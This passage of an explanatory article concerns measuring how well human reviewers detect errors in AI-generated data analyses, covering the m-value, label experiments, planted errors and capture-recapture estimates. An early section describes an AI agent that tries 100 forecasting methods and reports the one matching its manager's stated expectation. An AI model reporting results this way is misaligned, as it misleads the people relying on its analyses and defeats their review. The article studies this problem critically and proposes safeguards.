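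Miao and colleagues asked people with PhD-level training in statistics to review 40 of the reports, with three reviewers for each. The reviewers saw a structured summary of the data, method and controls, with about as much detail as a published paper. They didn't know that an AI had done the work or which belief it had started with. They had to decide whether the analysis had an error serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy.

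A majority passed 31 of the 40 reports, including reports on both sides of each question. Miao and colleagues take this as a sign that the opposing conclusions came from sound analyses.

However, the reviewers often disagreed. Their agreement score (Gwet's AC1) was 0.30, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Because the average reviewer passed 69 percent of the reports, this score implies that two reviewers gave the same verdict about 60 percent of the time.

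If each reviewer had passed 69 percent of the reports at random, any two would have agreed about 57 percent of the time, and a majority would have passed about 77 percent of the reports. Both figures are very close to the real ones. So the vote is weak evidence that the 31 reports were sound, and it doesn't show that the reviewers could tell sound analyses from unsound ones. It also doesn't measure how often reviewers catch serious errors, because nobody knew which reports contained them.

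#### Why the report can't reveal the choice

Suppose the manager tells her agent that she expects a strong year. The agent tries 100 ways of forecasting growth, gets answers between 1 and 9 percent, and reports one that gives 8 percent. The colleague checks the data, the formulas and the method, and finds nothing wrong. An analyst who had chosen that method before seeing any results would have given him the same file, so he can't tell which happened, however long he reviews it.

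When there is no real effect, a statistical test at the usual 5 percent level has a 5 percent chance of finding one anyway. If an agent runs 20 independent tests and reports any that succeed, the chance of at least one false finding rises to 64 percent. Models fitted to the same data overlap a great deal, so trying 100 of them raises the risk far less than running 100 independent tests would, but the risk is still higher than the 5 percent a reader would assume.

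The colleague might suspect that 8 percent is too high. To know whether it is unusual, though, he would have to know what other reasonable methods would have given. Miao and colleagues propose measuring this with an m-value. They have many agents with different beliefs analyse the same data, keep every model that passes an AI review, and see where the reported result falls among them:

*m* = 2 × min(share of results at or below the reported one, share at or above it)

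If 3 of 100 forecasts came out at 8 percent or more, *m* would be 2 × 0.03, or 0.06. A low *m* means that few other analyses gave a result as extreme. Miao and colleagues calculated *m* for 897 estimates that human teams had reported on immigration, and found that 13.5 percent had an *m* below 0.05. If the teams had picked their analyses at random from the agents' collection, about 5 percent would have had an *m* that low.

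A low m-value doesn't show that an analysis is wrong. An analyst may get an unusual result because she alone noticed and corrected a fault in the data. The measure also depends on which analyses the agents produce and on the AI reviewer that filters them, whose verdict matched the human majority on only 28 of the 40 reports, though changing the model that produced the analyses made little difference to the m-values.

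Human researchers also try several analyses and report the one they like, but AI agents make this much cheaper. Each agent took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. Agents may not all choose results this way, though. Miao and colleagues cite two other 2026 studies in which slanted wording alone shifted agents' estimates only modestly, while explicit prompts inflated them more. In the finance study, agents without an assigned belief often made identical choices.

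The manager can also require a log of every model her agent fits, which human analysts rarely keep. Her colleague can then see that 8 percent was near the top of the range. As with the row count for a join, the software that runs the agent should produce this log, not the agent.

### No comparison with human work

None of the four studies had its reviewers check human-made analyses as well. The studies also differ in ways that make them hard to combine.

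| Study | Reviewers | Did researchers know what was wrong? | What reviewers believed about the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virk and Liu | Marketing and sales staff | Only in part | An AI |
| Gu and colleagues | Employees who analyse data | Yes | An AI that an intern had used |
| Beck and colleagues | Online workers | Yes | An AI, although people wrote the numbers |
| Miao and colleagues | People with advanced statistical training | No | Nothing about an AI |

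Comparing the 67 percent from the emissions tables with Panko's 63 percent can't show whether reviewing AI-made work is harder, because the tasks differed. Panko's students spent 45 minutes on a whole spreadsheet, while the online workers compared single numbers with a table in front of them. If the same workers had believed that a person had copied the numbers, they might have caught 85 percent of the errors, which would mean the AI label lowered detection by 18 points. They might also have caught only 55 percent, which would mean the label raised it by 12.

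Beck and colleagues also wrote the numbers themselves and gave every participant the AI label, so they couldn't measure the effect of the label or of real AI-made work. The reviewers in Miao and colleagues' study saw real AI-made work but had no reason to treat it differently from a person's, so the study can't show how people review work they know an AI made.

Evidence from programming has a similar gap. In the experiment on training models to win approval, people judged AI-written programs with known faults, but no human-written ones. At the software company that doubled its output, staff reviewed both human and AI-written changes as part of their normal work. But nobody counted the errors in either kind, so the slightly higher number of comments on AI-written changes doesn't show which errors reviewers missed.

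## How could a detection rate for AI-made analyses be measured?

Researchers could measure this rate by giving the same tasks to human analysts and an AI agent, independently determining which results contain errors, and randomly assigning reviewers to the human or AI work. Without random assignment, a company might send the AI's work to its most junior staff, and a low detection rate would then reflect the reviewers' inexperience as much as the difficulty of finding the AI's errors.

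### Separating the work from the label

When a company switches to AI, both the analyses and the author named on them change. An experiment can separate the effects of these two changes by labelling half of the human-made analyses "AI" and half of the AI-made ones "human". The detection rates below are invented.

| | Labelled as human work | Labelled as AI work |
|---|---|---|
| Made by people | 60 percent | 66 percent |
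| Made by AI | 44 percent | 50 percent |

Here the detection rate is 16 points lower for AI-made work under either label, and the AI label raises it by 6 points, perhaps because it makes people suspicious. The manager compares the top left cell with the bottom right, so she sees a fall of 10 points. If her colleague didn't know that an AI had made the forecasts, the fall would be 16 points.

The two effects may not simply add up. For example, the label might help only with AI-made work. Comparing the four groups would show this, but measuring such an interaction takes about four times as many reviews as measuring an equally large effect of the work alone.

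Reviewers should get the same amount of time for each analysis, and nobody should check both versions of a task, because the first would give away the answer to the second. Researchers should count false alarms as well as the errors found. They should also ask reviewers afterwards who they thought had made each analysis, because the style may reveal that it came from an AI.

Several experiments, mostly on code, have varied whether work is labelled as human or AI. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026), 385 participants accepted or rejected a proposed change labelled as human or AI work. They accepted more wrong changes when the code was complex, but the label had no statistically supported effect. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues,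 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed the same four pieces of code, with a randomly assigned note saying whether the code's author had used AI. The note didn't change their ratings or how many comments they left. Three of the pieces contained planted bugs, but the results don't include the share that engineers found. Nearly all of these engineers used AI to write code, and the researchers couldn't tell how many had noticed the note.

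Other results suggest that a label does change how people read. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), 32 practitioners reviewed code that people had written before October 2021, some of it labelled as the output of an invented AI tool. They looked at the labelled code for longer, up to 60 percent longer when it was complex, but their eye movements suggested that they read it no more thoroughly. The researchers also planted faults but chose not to score whether anyone found them. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), developers who knew that an AI had written the code did better at checking and repairing it, although only 28 people took part.

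*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence on the effect of AI labels as mixed. In its survey of 239 practitioners, 61 percent said they require more evidence before approving an AI-written change. That is hard to reconcile with the experiments in which the label made no difference, so a study of detection should count the errors people find instead of asking how careful they are.

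All of these experiments kept the code the same and changed only what people believed about it, so they can't show whether an AI's errors are harder to find. Real work also can't always be labeled simply "human" or "AI". *Label Over Logic?* (2026) tested how 505 people judged faulty arguments in news comments under five conditions, including two for joint human and AI authorship and one with no label. An analytics team would need similar joint-authorship conditions if its analysts edit the AI's drafts.

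### Who decides what counts as an error?

If the researchers count only errors that somebody noticed, the detection rate comes out too high. Suppose a set of forecasts contains 20 errors, the expert panel knows about 15, and a reviewer finds 9 of those. The reviewer's measured rate is 60 percent, but the true rate is 45 percent. The five errors the panel missed are likely to be omissions and unsuitable methods, which are the errors the researchers most need to count.

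The experts therefore need much more time than the reviewers, and they shouldn't know who made each analysis. Even then they may be unsure. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged criticisms of published papers one by one. One thought an AI reviewer was right that a check was missing, but couldn't be certain without reading all the code, because the check might have been somewhere else.

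Simulated data would help. If researchers generate sales figures with a true growth rate of 4 percent, they know that a forecast of 8 percent contains an error, although they still have to find the step that caused it. But simulated data contain only the complications that the researchers thought to include.

### How many errors does a study need?

The number of errors needed to estimate a detection rate is

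*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *m*²

where *p* is the rate the researchers expect, *m* is the margin of error they will accept, and 1.96 is the usual multiplier for 95 percent confidence. For a rate of 60 percent and a margin of 10 points, *n* is about 92.

If 5 percent of analyses are wrong, and each of those contains one error, researchers need 1,840 analyses to get 92 errors. At an hour each, the manager's colleague would spend all of his ten hours a week on them for about three and a half years. An expert would first have to check all 1,840 even more thoroughly to learn where the errors were.

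Comparing detection rates for two sources of analyses takes a larger study than measuring one rate. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 60 to 50 percent, reviewers must encounter nearly 400 errors from each source. Having several reviewers check the same analysis reduces the number of analyses needed, but the result then depends heavily on which few errors the study contains, as it did in Anderson's experiment.

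Harder tasks would make errors easier to collect. GPT-5.4 has an error rate of 65 percent on predictive questions, so 142 analyses would be enough to yield 92 errors. But the measured detection rate would apply to hard questions, and reviewers who saw errors in most analyses might search differently from those who rarely see them.

### Planted or natural errors?

Planting errors avoids most of this work, since adding one error to each of 92 correct analyses would be enough. It also lets a researcher put the same error into human-made and AI-made work.

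Planted errors can't settle whether the detection rate for human-made analyses carries over to AI-made ones. If the researcher puts identical errors into both, the experiment excludes any difference between the errors that people and AI models make. Measuring the overall rate requires natural errors, and planted ones can then help explain why the rate differs.

Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. In the 1970s Harlan Mills proposed estimating the number of faults in a program by adding artificial ones and seeing what share the testers caught. Suppose the manager plants 20 errors, and her colleague finds 12 of them along with 6 natural ones. He caught 60 percent of the planted errors, so she would estimate that there were 10 natural errors and 4 remain. But if he catches only 30 percent of natural errors, there were 20, and 14 remain. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture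 Models to Control Software Inspections*, by Briand, El Emam and colleagues, cites Musa and colleagues' objection that planted faults are much easier to find than real ones.

Researchers sometimes deliberately choose errors that reviewers can detect. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), an AI model proposed errors to insert into research manuscripts, and the researchers then checked that reviewers could detect them. The errors were contradictions, such as a number in the abstract that did not match a table. This is a reasonable way to make a fair test, but it leaves out forecasts that use an unsuitable method consistently.

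### A hundred planted errors in ten papers

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, ten in each, and had AI models and two commercial reviewing tools look for them. The detection rate varied widely by system. The best, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 errors, and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93.

The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statements about preregistration (publishing the analysis plan in advance) and about having reported every measure. A careful reader might have asked about unreported measures, but none of the systems did. Human reviewers of spreadsheets are also weak at spotting omissions, but these reviewers were AI systems, so the result doesn't directly show how people would have done.

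The figure of 71 also depends on how hard Litvak made the planted errors to find. The models found nearly everything in his first set, so he revised it several times and began deleting text as well as changing it. An AI model judged which comments matched which errors, and Litvak checked only some of its decisions.

He didn't measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments and caught 71 of the planted errors, so more than 400 comments probably matched nothing he had planted. Some may have been mistaken, and others may have pointed to real flaws in the original papers. A researcher who plants errors can't tell these apart unless they know that the rest of the work is correct.

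The largest gap is that nobody knows how closely the 100 errors resemble those in real papers. Litvak spread them evenly over a list of 62 kinds, but some kinds are surely more common than others. Ideally he would weight each kind by its natural frequency. He suggests estimating that frequency from what the reviewers find. If they catch only 10 percent of some kind of error, he would assume there are ten times as many as they found.

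This calculation fails for errors that nobody catches, because it becomes zero divided by zero, and the true number could be anything. It is also unreliable when the numbers are small. With 100 errors over 62 kinds, most kinds have only one or two examples, and catching one error out of two is too little data to estimate a detection rate.

### Estimating the errors that two reviewers both missed

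Capture-recapture can estimate a detection rate without planted errors. Biologists use it to count animals by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many of the next catch carry a mark. To apply it to errors, two reviewers check the same forecast separately and compare their lists.

Suppose the first finds 12 errors, the second finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the errors that the first one found. If he finds half of all errors, then his 10 are half of the total, which must be 20. In general,

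estimated total = (found by the first × found by the second) ÷ found by both

If one reviewer finds 12 errors and a second finds 10, with 6 found by both, they have found 16 different errors (12 + 10 − 6). The estimated total is 20 (12 × 10 / 6), so about 4 remain. The estimated detection rate is 60 percent for the first reviewer and 50 percent for the second.

With so few errors, the estimate is unstable. If the reviewers had shared 5 errors, the estimated total would be 24, and if they had shared 7, it would be about 17. If they had shared none, the formula would give no estimate. The manager could make the estimate more stable by adding up the counts from many forecasts. If her records show only how many errors each person found, and not which ones, *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) describes a method that uses counts from several items and doesn't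 need the overlap, though it is less precise.

A larger sample doesn't fix the more serious problem of shared blind spots. Suppose the forecast also has 10 missing items that neither reviewer would ever notice. The reviewers' lists don't change, so the estimate is still 20 errors, but the real total is 30. That leaves 14 errors undetected instead of 4, and the first reviewer's detection rate is 40 percent, not 60.

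The estimate can be too low even when reviewers are able to find every error. If an analysis has 15 easy errors that each reviewer finds 80 percent of the time and 15 hard ones that each finds 10 percent of the time, each reviewer finds 13.5 errors on average, and 9.75 of those are found by both. The estimate is then about 19 errors instead of 30. Most of the shared errors are easy ones, which makes both reviewers look more thorough than they are. If one reviewer instead concentrates on the data and the other on the formulas, they share few errors and the estimate is too high.

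Briand and colleagues tested such methods on NASA software professionals' reviews of requirements documents with known errors. The estimates were usually too low, and none was accurate enough with fewer than four reviewers. With four or five, the best methods were typically off by 5 to 16 percent. *Evaluation of capture recapture models* (2008) later tested such methods on naturally occurring errors and found that estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after a second.

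Few offices can spare four people for one forecast. In *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999) argue that two may be enough for the simpler decision of whether to check the document again. In their example, reviewers find 20 of 30 errors and the method estimates a total of 24. A company that wants at least 57 percent found would still be correct to let the document through, since both the estimated share (83 percent) and the true share (67 percent) are above that threshold. In simulations, a version of the formula corrected for small samples did better than never checking again.

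The manager's forecast with ten invisible omissions would go wrong even on this easier test. The reviewers appear to have found 80 percent of the errors but actually found only 53 percent, so the forecast should have had another check.

### What a company can do in the meantime

The manager could plant errors in the analyses her colleague normally checks. Airports do this already, by adding pictures of weapons to a small share of bag X-rays. If she plants one error in every ten analyses and he checks ten a week, she will have 20 results after twenty weeks, and a detection rate of 60 percent would have a margin of about 21 points either way. Getting 92 results would take nearly two years. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends combining data over time and using a large, representative set of planted items, so she shouldn't judge anybody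 on five or six results.

Somebody has to make each planted error realistic, record it and remove it before anyone uses the forecast. Planted errors can also make reviewers more alert, so she should keep planting them permanently if she wants the measured detection rate to match that of her actual review process.

An easier step is for her colleague to record the kind of each error he finds, which takes him a minute or two each time. The log undercounts the kinds he tends to miss, but she can correct for this by dividing each count by a published detection rate, as Litvak proposes. The rates are the ones from the earlier example.

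| Kind of error | Errors in the log | Assumed detection rate | Estimated errors present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation slip | 12 | 80 percent | 15 |
| Wrong method | 5 | 50 percent | 10 |
| Omission | 1 | 25 percent | 4 |

Suppose a reviewer catches 18 errors, one of them an omission, out of an estimated 29. He seems to have caught 62 percent. But if he finds only 5 percent of omissions, the one he caught represents 20, which raises the estimated total to 45 and lowers his detection rate to 40 percent. This reweighting takes little work, but its accuracy depends on detection rates borrowed from other studies, and those vary widely. *A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) reports rates for software inspections from 8.5 to 92.7 percent, with a median of 30.

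She should repeat the measurement when the AI model changes, and update the planted errors. If they are copied from the old model's mistakes, her colleague may catch the same share of them as before even though the new model makes different mistakes. To update them, an expert would have to check a sample of the new forecasts thoroughly. At three hours each, thirty forecasts would take 90 hours. If a fifth of them are wrong, with one error each, the expert will find at most six errors. Six might be enough to notice a new kind of mistake, but it is far too few to estimate how the detection rate has changed, and the model may change again before she has collected more.
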